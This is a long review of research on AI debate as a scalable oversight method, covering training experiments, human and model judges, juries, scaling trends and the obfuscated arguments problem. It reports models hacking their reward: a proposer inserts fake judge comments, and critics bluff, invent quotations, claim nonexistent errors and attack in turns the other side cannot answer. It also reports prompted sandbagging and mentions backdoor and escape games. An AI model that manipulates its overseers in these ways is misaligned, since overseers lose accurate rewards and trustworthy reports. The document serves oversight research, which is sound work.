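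The percentage represents only two extra correct answers per hundred, and it depends on an RLVR figure from a single run. If the true RLVR peak were 75.9%, the bottom of the researchers' 95% interval, debate would have recovered about two-thirds of the gap. The researchers estimated a 99.87% probability that debate peaked higher than the other method that used the judge, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because they counted repeated attempts at the same problem as independent evidence.

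Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stays near its peak than how high the peak is. On a fuzzy task, a developer can't tell when accuracy has started to fall. Under RLAIF, the reward would keep rising, so the developer would probably keep training. A method that stays near its best result is much safer when the developer can't measure accuracy.

However, slower learning may explain part of the plateau. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player training stable, and only half of each batch trained the proposer. So after the same number of steps, the debate proposer had had less chance to learn to fool the judge. But slower learning doesn't obviously explain the higher peak, and the two methods also produced very different behaviour.

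### What the players learned

The RLAIF proposer learned to insert comments into its solutions that seemed to come from the judge or a critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The proposer also adopted an authoritative tone and declared some problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

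These tricks also worked on new problems. When Kenton and colleagues trained models on only a fifth of the data, those trained with RLVR did much worse on new problems than on practised ones, while the corresponding gap in reward under RLAIF widened only a little. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, whereas the mathematics differs from problem to problem. A model might therefore learn to hack the judge from fairly few examples and then do it on any problem.

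The debate proposer didn't develop the same tricks, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. The critic learned to point out steps that the proposer had skipped, which persuaded the judge. It also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, but these objections rarely won a majority of the votes.

Telling the critic to be honest made no lasting difference. One set of instructions told it to confirm correct solutions and described misleading the judge as a failure. Another told it to present the strongest evidence against the solution. Under both sets, critics often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, because conceding earned them nothing. Elasky and colleagues' positive results came from critics that were free to agree, but critics trained with a zero-sum reward will probably stop agreeing.

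### Why the critic needed a word limit

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long answers. The proposer's accuracy collapsed, probably because a proposer that always loses gets the same reward for correct and wrong answers, and so has nothing to learn from.

Kenton and colleagues conclude that judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players. Accuracy was similar with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, but at 150 words the critic used more bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the debate. But even 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle error in a long proof. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* also lists preventing judge exploitation as an open challenge.

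In a post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues argue that the critic's dishonesty matters less than it might seem, because a deployed model would give only the proposer's first answer. The critic's job is to test that answer as hard as possible, like a defence lawyer who argues a case whether or not the client is guilty. The critic also has the advantage of moving second, so it can tailor its attack to the solution, while the proposer has to write a solution that can withstand any attack.

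This defence is reasonable for the proposer's answers. But the same model plays both roles, so training also gives it practice at bluffing. The researchers leave the effects of debate training on deception to future work.

They also tested whether a critic could learn to persuade the judge of the truth. They trained critics on solutions from a fixed version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, with rewards based on the answer key. A critic rewarded for classifying the solutions correctly learned to do so reasonably well, but one rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict improved only slowly. The model could therefore learn to recognise wrong answers, which Elasky and colleagues' condition for useful debate requires of a critic, but it had difficulty convincing the judge. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or too hard to change.

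Some simpler remedies failed. Showing the judge two solutions and asking it to pick the better one led to faster hacking than RLAIF did. When the proposer had to write short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked at a lower level and then fell quickly.

### Weaker judges and instructions to mislead

Kenton and colleagues also made the judge weaker by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than fifty words. RLAIF then led to hacking sooner. Debate with one critique held up better, and debate that added a rebuttal from the proposer held up best. With the rebuttal, the proposer's accuracy nearly matched its accuracy under the ordinary judge with one critique. Adding the rebuttal did not help under the ordinary judge.

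This is some of the better evidence for longer debates, since in most earlier experiments one critique was enough. The debates were unpleasant to read. The critic invented quotations and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem, and the proposer responded with capital letters and its own accusations. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics after these debates than after a critique alone.

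In another experiment, the researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers. At first it obeyed, sometimes clumsily, as when it wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". With training, it soon stopped following the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak. The researchers think solving the problem was the easiest way to win.

In one experiment with the weakened judge, the critic was also instructed to argue for the wrong verdict. Throughout training, it kept claiming arithmetic errors that didn't exist, and the judge often accepted those claims. The proposer still reached about its usual peak accuracy.

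These results are encouraging but not specific to debate, because RLAIF also overcame the instruction to give wrong answers before reward hacking began. Kenton and colleagues call prompted misalignment a relatively mild test. A model that lies only because it was told to can stop as soon as lying is no longer rewarded, but a model that had acquired a goal of its own during training might continue.

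### Learning from a judge that is usually wrong

Kenton and colleagues also discuss a similar experiment that Wells and colleagues ran at about the same time. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, the judge was the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and the problems came from MATH, an older and easier set of competition questions. The proposer's answers improved, and its final accuracy was between that of an unopposed proposer and that of a model trained with RLVR.

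The judge, meanwhile, got much worse. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In the longer version of the debate, the critic sometimes agreed with the proposer at first, then attacked in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. A judge as capable as the debaters also got worse, but more slowly. The size of debate's advantage is uncertain because each condition was run only once and the researchers put more work into the instructions for debate than into those for the unopposed proposer.

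A proposer can improve even while the judge rejects most of its correct answers, because training compares answers with one another, and correct answers need only earn more reward than wrong ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 of every 100 answers are correct.

| Situation | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judge right overall | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The critic is still a novice | 90% | 40% | 84% | Correct answers |
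| The critic attacks everything | 30% | 5% | 43% | Correct answers, less strongly |
| The judge nearly always believes the critic | 2% | 2% | 21% | Neither |
| The judge prefers wrong answers | 5% | 15% | 21% | Wrong answers |

The judge's accuracy alone is a poor guide to what the proposer is learning. In the second row, the judge is right less than half the time, but a correct answer is still six times as likely to earn a reward as a wrong one. The judge's overall accuracy is the same in the last two rows, but the proposer learns nothing in one and learns to give wrong answers in the other.

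In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out the theory for a common reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same problem. They define J as the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted. The average advantage of a correct answer over a wrong one is J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. In the first row of the table, J is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.4, which gives 1.25. In the second, J is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, which gives 0.58. The push towards correct answers is therefore about half as strong in the second row as in the first.

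Their theory predicts that reward errors slow learning without changing the final result when J is positive, stop learning when J is zero, and make the model worse when J is negative. They trained a small Qwen model on programming problems with artificial errors in the rewards, and its performance switched between improving and getting worse where the theory predicted. The theory also assumes that the model sometimes produces a correct answer, since otherwise there is nothing to reward.

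Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found similar tolerance for incorrect test results in a larger Qwen model in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. For some groups of attempts at a programming problem, they reversed every test result. Reversing up to 20% of the groups lowered the final score by less than one percentage point on average, although the estimates are uncertain enough that the true loss could be larger. Performance dropped substantially when they reversed 40%.

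But random errors are much easier to tolerate than errors that a model can cause on purpose. Suppose a judge accepts 30% of correct answers and 5% of ordinary wrong ones, but 60% of wrong answers that contain a fake note of approval. If one wrong answer in a hundred contains the note, the judge still accepts fewer than 6% of wrong answers overall, so J looks safely positive. But the judge accepts wrong answers with the note twice as often as correct answers, so training will make the note more common. By the time half of the wrong answers contain it, the judge accepts about 33% of wrong answers, compared with 30% of correct ones.

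The RLAIF proposer's impersonations probably worked this way. Plesner and colleagues say that their artificial errors do not model persistent blind spots in a verifier. When they replaced the tests with a model that predicted the results, the best score was 0.87 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and 0.70 with a 4-billion-parameter verifier, compared with 0.90 with real tests. They did only one run with each verifier.

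Wells and colleagues' result is therefore less reassuring than the rising accuracy suggests. The critic had not yet pushed the judge to the point where correct answers lost their advantage, but its reward encouraged it to push further. A longer run could end in the third row of the table, as Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs without word limits seem to have done.

*RLAC* (2025) describes one way to stop a critic from winning with unfounded criticisms. The critic flags one claim as wrong, such as a date in a biography of Michael Jackson, and an external validator checks it. The critic earns a reward only if the claim is wrong. The method works only where such a validator exists.

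### Choosing the best of many answers

Reinforcement learning is hard to interpret when both debaters change at once. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N sampling instead. The debaters were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with private reasoning turned off, and the main judge was Qwen3.6-35B. For each problem, the researchers generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution, and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which cost about $500. They could then make either debater stronger by choosing its best response from a larger sample of those already generated.

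For example, suppose the judge gives a wrong solution a 90% chance of being correct and a right one an 80% chance. Without a critic, best-of-N sampling would choose the wrong solution. If critiques lower those estimates to 20% and 60%, it chooses the right one. To make the critic stronger, the researchers gave more weight to the critiques that lowered the judge's estimate most.

They used 28 problems that Claude Sonnet found difficult: programming problems, coloured-grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and mathematical proofs in Lean. Lean is a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, but the judge had to assess the proofs by reading them.

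On the programming problems, choosing the solution that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy when there was no critic. Adding a critic reversed this effect. On the puzzles, the same method raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points even without a critic.

Making the critic stronger had no measurable effect on accuracy for any of the three kinds of problem. The experiment could have missed a small benefit, since selecting more heavily from a fixed pool also makes the estimates noisier. In a follow-up comment, one of the researchers reported that averaging the judge's reaction over many ordinary critiques and rebuttals helped a lot, but picking out the most damaging ones added very little, except on programming problems with both a critique and a rebuttal. This suggests that most of the benefit came from getting several opinions rather than from making them more adversarial.

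Stronger critics did help on some programming problems, where they were better at finding inputs that made the program fail. In one problem, a token moves at random around a network with several arms, and the program has to calculate the average number of moves needed to visit every point. The proposer had guessed a formula from a single example. A weak critic tried the case of two arms with one point each, made a mistake, and concluded that the formula's answer of 6 was right. The judge then gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. When a stronger critic tried the same case and said that the answer should be 4, the judge put the chance at zero.

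The program and the stronger critique were both wrong. The correct answer is 5, because it takes one move to reach the first point, one to move back, and an average of three more to reach the other point. A result like this counts as a success for the critic because the judge reached the right verdict, even though it did so by relying on a false calculation.

Adding a rebuttal from the proposer improved accuracy on the programming problems and puzzles but reduced it on the Lean proofs. The rebuttal persuaded the judge to accept more Lean proofs, and a smaller share of the accepted proofs were correct. The instructions forbade the proposer to admit a mistake, which may have made matters worse because it had to defend even proofs it could see were broken. Giving the proposer more room to think before answering worked better than debate on the Lean proofs, but worse on the other two kinds of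 problem.

### Why the results differ

Kenton and colleagues think Wells and colleagues' problems were too easy. Qwen could already solve most of them, and they suspect Wells and colleagues therefore limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (several hundred words) to leave it some room to improve. The judge and critic could also assess most solutions well from the start. On such problems, a critic has few real errors to find and might improve mainly by becoming more persuasive. This explanation is plausible but untested, since neither team has repeated its experiment with the other's problems.

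Kenton and colleagues also used more capable debaters and updated all of the model's parameters in training, but they haven't tested how much either choice mattered. When they weakened the judge and changed nothing else, hacking developed faster. Wells and colleagues saw the same pattern when they compared their two judges. Very small models may fail for other reasons. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models with one billion parameters on a more complicated form of debate, and the models settled into useless strategies. They argue that scale alone doesn't explain the failure, but an experiment with such small models can't establish that.

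Word limits are the best supported of the proposed explanations. Kenton and colleagues' runs went badly without a limit and well with one. Wells and colleagues let critics write several times the maximum allowed in those successful runs. However, the runs without limits were preliminary, and nobody has tested whether a 150-word limit would stop the spurious attacks in Wells and colleagues' experiment.

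The two teams' findings are also closer than they first appear. In both experiments, the proposer's answers improved more with a critic than without one, and the critic learned to bluff. The results differ mainly in how well the judge resisted the bluffing. That comparison is rough because Wells and colleagues reported the judge's accuracy, which drops sharply when most answers are correct and the judge becomes too harsh.

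The conflict over whether the critic needs training is harder to explain. Kenton and colleagues found that debate with a fixed critic did no better than RLAIF, and sometimes worse. They concluded that training both players together was essential. But Arcadia Alignment found that a fixed critic provided nearly all of the benefit.

The amount of optimisation might explain this. A proposer that chooses among 20 solutions can use only tricks it produces by chance, whereas one that trains for many steps can discover what a fixed critic misses and exploit it on every problem. Kenton and colleagues also used fixed critics that were different models from the one in training, and tried them only in preliminary runs. Arcadia Alignment suggests that its proposers may not have faced enough optimisation pressure for a stronger critic to matter.

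## Can human judges be relied on to decide debates?

On a fuzzy task, only the judge's verdict ties the reward to the truth. Kenton and colleagues found that training had already exposed weaknesses in model judges. The judges in the 2018 proposal were meant to be people, who may have weaknesses of their own.

### Errors that debaters can aim for

Debaters influence which question the judge ends up settling, so a dishonest one can exploit even rare errors if the judge makes them consistently. Suppose a debate could end on any of a million small questions, and people reliably get a thousand of them wrong, an error rate of 0.1%. If a dishonest debater learns to steer half of its debates to one of those thousand questions, the judge will get half of its debates wrong.

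*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), a post from the UK AI Security Institute, describes this problem and suggests a partial remedy. One debater, Alice, defends a statement, and the other, Bob, attacks it. Bob may replace the judge's answers to a small fraction of questions, say one in a thousand, with any answers he likes. Alice can then win only if her argument still holds without any such small set of judgments. If her case for the safety of a bridge rests entirely on the judge's opinion of one weld, Bob can replace that opinion and win. She has a better chance if many separate observations support her case.

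The one-in-a-thousand figure is hard to interpret because it depends on which questions are counted. People may be reliable on ordinary questions but unreliable on the strange ones that trained debaters bring them. Comments on the post raised two more problems. The questions relevant to a narrow dispute might make up less than a thousandth of all questions, so Bob could overrule every one of them. It is also unclear how to measure the judge's error rate without an answer key. One suggested reply was to raise Bob's allowance until the AIs stop making progress on their task, then lower it a little. This bases the allowance on how much overruling still leaves the AIs able to make progress, which may have little to do with how often people are wrong.

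### People who changed their minds

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro et al., October 2026) tested 507 people on ten subjects in science and technology outside their expertise. Each participant saw two statements, chose the one that seemed true, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false one was that the government funded exploratory research and then decided the flights weren't viable.

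Some participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns each of up to 100 words, and chose again. Others questioned a single copy that argued for an assigned statement. The researchers told participants not to look anything up, and there were no verified quotations, so participants had to rely mostly on general knowledge and on which side sounded more plausible.

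Of the 92 people in the main debate group, 38 (41.3%) chose the true statement before the debate and 53 (57.6%) chose it afterwards. Nineteen switched to the true statement and four switched away from it. Among the 80 people who questioned a consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, but average confidence rose from 57 to 73.

The improvement after debate is statistically significant even after correction for the number of comparisons (p = 0.028), but its size is less certain. The debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, while the other groups started close to 50%, so part of the rise may be a recovery from an unlucky start. With only 92 people, the 95% interval around the final 57.6% also runs from about 47% to 68%, which includes 50%.

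Two other groups in the study also read a debate and answered alone before discussing it with anyone. Combining them with the first group gives a better estimate of the benefit. Of the 324 people, 48.5% answered correctly before reading the debate and 58.6% did afterwards. Fifty-eight switched to the right answer and 25 switched away from it. The benefit is therefore probably nearer 10 percentage points than 16, but it is unlikely to be due to chance.

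The evidence comparing debate with consultancy is weaker. Carro and colleagues report no direct test between the two for human judges. Going by their counts, the two groups' final accuracy differed by 9 points, which could easily be chance. Their changes in accuracy differed by about 19 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 36.

People who began with a false general belief, such as that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft, improved most, from 20% to 44% correct. But more than half of them still chose the false statement after the debate. The honest debater could refute the claim about supersonic aircraft by pointing out that Concorde had carried passengers from 1976, yet even a fact that memorable may not persuade someone who can't check it.

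Participants' confidence gave some indication of whether their verdicts were right. Keeping only the verdicts given with a confidence of at least 85 raised accuracy from 61% to 75%, but discarded almost three-quarters of them. A developer could base rewards only on confident verdicts, but debaters would then have a reason to make judges feel confident. People's confidence can also rise for bad reasons. In Recchia and colleagues' main experiment, participants became more confident in a model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

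### Claims that people already have opinions about

A supervisor will often have views on the matter under debate. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources, and judges could question them between rounds.

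Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. Sceptics improved about as much with debate as people with mainstream views did, which is encouraging. However, sceptics also improved with consultancy, and debate's advantage for them was 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant, compared with 15.2 points for people with mainstream views.

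Much of debate's value came from helping judges keep answers that were already right. In 140 of the consultancies, a judge who started with the right answer faced a consultant defending the wrong one, and only 49% of these judges kept their answer. Judges with mainstream views abandoned a right answer in 23% of consultancy sessions and 9% of debate sessions.

These figures come from many sessions judged by only a few people. Judgments by the same person are not independent, so simple comparisons between sessions probably overstate how certain the results are. When Rahman and colleagues used a statistical model that accounted for this, they found no statistically significant difference in debate's advantage between the two belief groups (p = 0.13).

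Both studies found smaller improvements than the earlier experiments with hidden stories, in which human judges could rely on verified quotations.

### Rewriting one side of a debate

The two studies had people read debates between ordinary finished models, so they don't show what happens when one debater uses tricks. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, using four detective stories. One AI accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had found most suspicious. Participants read only the debate, and the debaters were told to stick to the facts of the story.

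The researchers rewrote one side's arguments in four ways. They anchored the reader on information introduced early, made the arguments longer, added logical fallacies such as false dilemmas, or used technical and legal jargon. They made two versions of each rewrite for each side of each story. With one plain debate per story, this made 68 debates. Each of the 369 participants judged one.

On average, the manipulations shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). A side that would otherwise win half the time would win about 59% of the time when it used a manipulation and 41% when its opponent did. The estimates for individual manipulations ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, and none was statistically significant. With about five readers for each manipulated debate, the experiment had enough data to detect the combined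 effect but not to establish which manipulations work.

The manipulations helped whichever side used them, so the result does not show that judges favor lies over the truth. If both debaters learned the same tricks, the effects might largely cancel out. But a dishonest debater may have more use for them, because an honest one can use its words to present evidence.

Liu and colleagues also screened the debates by showing each manipulated version to six models. They kept a version only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the manipulated side and none moved the other way. Otherwise they generated a new one. The 8.6 points are therefore not an estimate of the usual effect of jargon or padding on a reader. But training also selects arguments that sway a judge, and far more thoroughly than this screening did. The screening resembles a weak form of best-of-N sampling against model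 judges, and the arguments it selected also swayed people. Models and people may therefore share some weaknesses, although measuring how much the selection mattered would require an unscreened set of debates.

The experiment was unfair to debate in one respect. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches but left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent never responded to the manipulation. An opponent that could say "this is a false choice" might have removed much of the manipulation's effect, and the argument for debate depends on such replies. The experiment mainly shows how well people judge when they have to notice the manipulation themselves.

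Only 30% of participants could say afterwards which side had been manipulative. Those people chose the manipulated side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. An opponent who exposed the trick might therefore help, but some participants may have been readier to see bias in a side they had already rejected.

Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Participants were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the honest side always spoke first in two of the stories and always spoke second in the other two. With only four stories, the difference could mean that two of the mysteries were easier.

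Participants identified the culprit only about half the time overall, so they learned little from the debates. People who are close to guessing are probably easy to sway. Among participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. This fits the earlier finding that debate helps most when it gives the judge something specific to check.

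### Juries

One response to fallible judges is to use several. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that a diverse jury might reduce the risk. In a recursive debate, which narrows to ever smaller claims, a dishonest debater can steer toward the claims the judge is most likely to get wrong, so the judge's accuracy on those claims matters more than its average accuracy. A jury makes such claims harder to find if its members tend to make different errors, but not if they all make the same ones.

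If three jurors are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority is right 65% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the majority is right only 60% of the time. On a question where each juror has a 40% chance of being right, a majority of independent jurors is right 35% of the time. Voting therefore lowers accuracy on the kind of question toward which a dishonest debater would want to steer the argument.

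After the experiment, Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. When the researchers gave confident judges more weight, the figures were 45.8% before and 65.3% afterwards. The latter was the highest final accuracy for any human condition in the study, but it represents only two more correct groups than the unweighted vote. The 19-point rise also overstates what people learned, since the same people's individual accuracy rose by 13 points and majority voting magnifies any change in individual accuracy that crosses 50%. There are too few groups to show whether the judges' errors were independent.

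In one group of participants, a few minutes of discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%, although confidence rose from 66 to 71. Separate votes take less time and, on this evidence, are no less accurate.

Panels of model judges had similar problems. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Seven copies that discussed the debate without having to agree also did no better. Discussion did help panels of seven judges drawn from different models, raising their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Those judges also had different demographic personas, so it's unclear which kind of diversity helped. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that shared weights and training data may make AI outputs more correlated than people's, which is a reason to expect trouble from panels of copies.

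In the panels of three copies, a judge who alone held the right answer abandoned it 26% of the time, while a judge who alone held the wrong answer switched to the right one 18% of the time. Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may be more persuasive in such panels, but the difference was not statistically significant. The clearer pattern was that judges followed the majority.

### Are people better judges than models?

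The title of Carro and colleagues' paper suggests they are, but the two kinds of judge started from very different positions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the researchers had not told the models to hold a particular belief.

| Judge and method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate (main group) | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| People, consultancy | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8 | 90.4 |
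| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 84.4 | 76.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B, debate | 72.3 | 47.5 |

People improved more than the larger models partly because the models already knew most of the answers. Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate with debate, but it was still right far more often than people were after they improved. Its decline was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.068), and GPT-5.2's improvement was barely significant (p = 0.044).

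To make the comparison fairer, the researchers told model judges to adopt a true or false belief about each subject. When the assigned belief was false, Claude's accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. But the researchers also told the models to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons, so these results may show how each model balanced two conflicting instructions more than how well it revises its beliefs.

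More seriously, the order of the arguments affected the small open models' judgments. When Gemma was assigned no belief, it was right 68% of the time if the argument for the true statement came first and 27% if it came second. Claude showed no significant effect of order in a similar test. A developer can cancel out this particular bias by running every debate in both orders, but has to discover the bias first.

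In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o was about as accurate as people (69.8% versus 70.1%). It reached 78.5% when it adopted the backgrounds and beliefs of the human participants and the debaters knew which persona it had. So the existing studies don't support the claim that people are generally better judges than models. Which judge does better seems to depend mainly on what each already knows about the subject, and judges will have little such knowledge about the problems for which developers would want debate.

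### Using human verdicts as a reward

People can correct their mistakes by reading a debate and still be open to manipulation. For example, a reader may learn something from both sides but favour the one that sounds more expert. Carro and colleagues compared people's answers before and after reading a debate, while Liu and colleagues compared verdicts on different versions of the same debate.

In Carro and colleagues' combined groups, people were right 58.6% of the time after a debate. If only the dishonest side gained the 8.6 points that Liu and colleagues measured, accuracy would fall to 50%, and the reward would no longer favour the truth. Starting from the 70.1% in Rahman and colleagues' study, accuracy would fall to about 61%, which would still push a model towards true answers, but more slowly. This is only a rough illustration, because the tasks were different and in real debates both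 sides would adapt. But it suggests that human verdicts leave little margin for error when judges cannot check the evidence.

Time is another obstacle. Each session in Rahman and colleagues' study took about 11 minutes, so 100,000 verdicts would take more than 18,000 hours. Developers would probably collect fewer human verdicts, train a model to predict them, and use that model as the judge. Training on many people's verdicts could average out their random mistakes, but the model would also learn the mistakes they share and add some of its own. Debaters could then practise against the same fixed judge any number of times, which is an ideal way to find its weaknesses.

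New human judges could catch some of this. If the model's scores kept rising while the new judges became less convinced, developers would know that the debaters were exploiting the model. But if the debaters had found a weakness that the model copied from people, the new judges would be convinced too, and developers wouldn't detect it this way.

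## Does any of this show that debate would work on superhuman systems?

Irving and colleagues proposed debate for AIs far more capable than the judge, and no experiment has tested that case. In Elasky and colleagues' successful pairings, the judge was a smaller or slightly older model from the same family as the debaters (Claude Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6, for example), and the researchers could look up which debater was right. To extend such results to superhuman debaters, researchers would need either a trend that holds across a wide range of gaps in capability between debaters and judge, or an explanation of why debate works that applies however capable the debaters are.

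### Extending the trend

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure such a trend. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and an AI that tries to defeat it. In each game, they gave every model one Elo rating for playing the overseer and another for playing the opponent. A player rated 400 points above another should win ten games for every one it loses.

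The researchers measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They then fitted lines showing how skill in each game changed with general ability, and used them to predict how often an overseer would succeed against an AI rated 400 points higher.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
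| Debate | Pick the right answer after three rounds of argument | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player in a group is secretly the killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden fault that the AI planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

The predicted success rate for debate is close to chance, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time. The rate is much higher than for the other three games, but random play almost never wins those. The prediction for debate is this low even though the calculation lets the overseer work through a chain of intermediate models when that improves its odds. Predicted success generally falls as the gap widens, and for debate it levels off at about 50%.

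The researchers also extrapolated the figure for a 400-point gap, since the models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, a maximum gap of 274 points. They used only 20 questions from each of four collections. The figure is therefore only a weak reason to doubt that debate copes with large gaps.

The slopes of the lines are more encouraging. On three of the four collections, more capable judges did better, while the debaters' general ability made little difference. On the fourth, neither mattered much. Engels and colleagues call this promising because it suggests a good judge might withstand very persuasive debaters. If the line for debaters stayed flat at all higher levels of ability, a judge would do as well against a superintelligence as against a small model.

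However, a more capable model improves both sides of a debate, so the effects may cancel out. Engels and colleagues say they would expect a flat line from an adversarial game. The flat line doesn't show what happens when a debater becomes better at defending falsehoods than its opponent is at exposing them, or when the two cooperate to fool the judge. The researchers left such cooperation out of scope, and they didn't train any model to win.

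The slopes also varied a lot between games. In Backdoor Code, the AI planting the fault gained more from general ability than the overseer did, mainly because stronger models more often produced a working fault. A trend measured on quiz questions may therefore not hold in debates about a large program.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

Trends can also break because stronger debaters use arguments that weaker ones couldn't construct. People have already produced one such kind of argument. Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, had people debate physics problems in front of a judge who had not seen the problems. Irving described the experiments in an August 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Barnes kept finding ways for the dishonest debater to win and changing the rules to prevent them, until she found one she could not prevent. The dishonest debater would give a long, complicated argument that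 sounded right and contained a mistake, but neither debater knew where the mistake was. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020.

For example, suppose Alice argues in a hundred steps that a dam will survive a severe flood. One of the steps is wrong and the dam will fail. Each step is a calculation that looks right to anyone who inspects it, and Alice doesn't know which one is wrong either. Bob has seen similar dams collapse, so he is sure there is a mistake, but he can choose only one step for the judge to examine. If he chooses at random, he has a 1% chance of finding the faulty one, so Alice wins at least 99 debates out of 100.

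The judge can't fix this by distrusting long arguments, because a sound argument about a better dam would look the same to her, with a hundred plausible steps and an opponent who insists that one of them must be wrong. If she sides with Alice whenever Bob can't find the mistake, false arguments win, but if she sides with Bob, he can defeat any true claim that needs a long argument.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives an example from arithmetic, which also goes back to Barnes. Alice says that a thousand-digit number is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. She divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Bob can quickly prove that the number isn't prime, but the fast tests for this don't reveal the factors, and finding them is far beyond any known method. He therefore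 knows that exactly one of her claims about the ranges is false but can't say which.

The 2018 theorem assumes that Bob has unlimited computing power, so this problem doesn't arise there. Irving told 80,000 Hours that there is still no good solution and that the problem could affect any method in which AIs help supervise AIs, including those without an opponent.

Recent experiments were unlikely to detect obfuscated arguments. The critics in Google DeepMind's experiments wrote at most 150 words, and most debates had three rounds or fewer, which is too short for a hundred-step argument. According to Irving, current models can argue back and forth for only a couple of turns before their accuracy drops, whereas people can debate for hours. He has also written that the experiments since 2020 were too underpowered in various ways to detect obfuscated arguments. The absence of these arguments so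 far is therefore very weak evidence that stronger debaters won't use them.

### What the theorems prove

Theorists have tried to design debates that an honest debater with limited computing power can win. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) considered questions that a known step-by-step procedure could settle given enough time, including procedures with steps that call for human judgment. They proved that an honest debater can win against a liar with vastly more computing power, using an amount of work that stays manageable as the procedure gets longer. The judge has to check only a small part of the work.

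Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob carries out the same procedure and points to the first step where his result differs from hers. In the dam example, this works if Bob can redo all hundred calculations correctly. It doesn't help if neither debater has a reliable procedure to follow.

That is a serious restriction, because capable AIs may not reach their conclusions by following procedures. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* relates its protocols to process-based feedback, which rewards an AI's reasoning instead of only its final result. But Irving expects models to guess an answer from experience and justify it afterwards, as people often do. For example, an engineer may correctly judge that a dam is unsafe long before she can explain why.

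Prover-estimator debate addresses obfuscation more directly because Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice can then challenge one of his estimates, and the debate moves on to that smaller claim.

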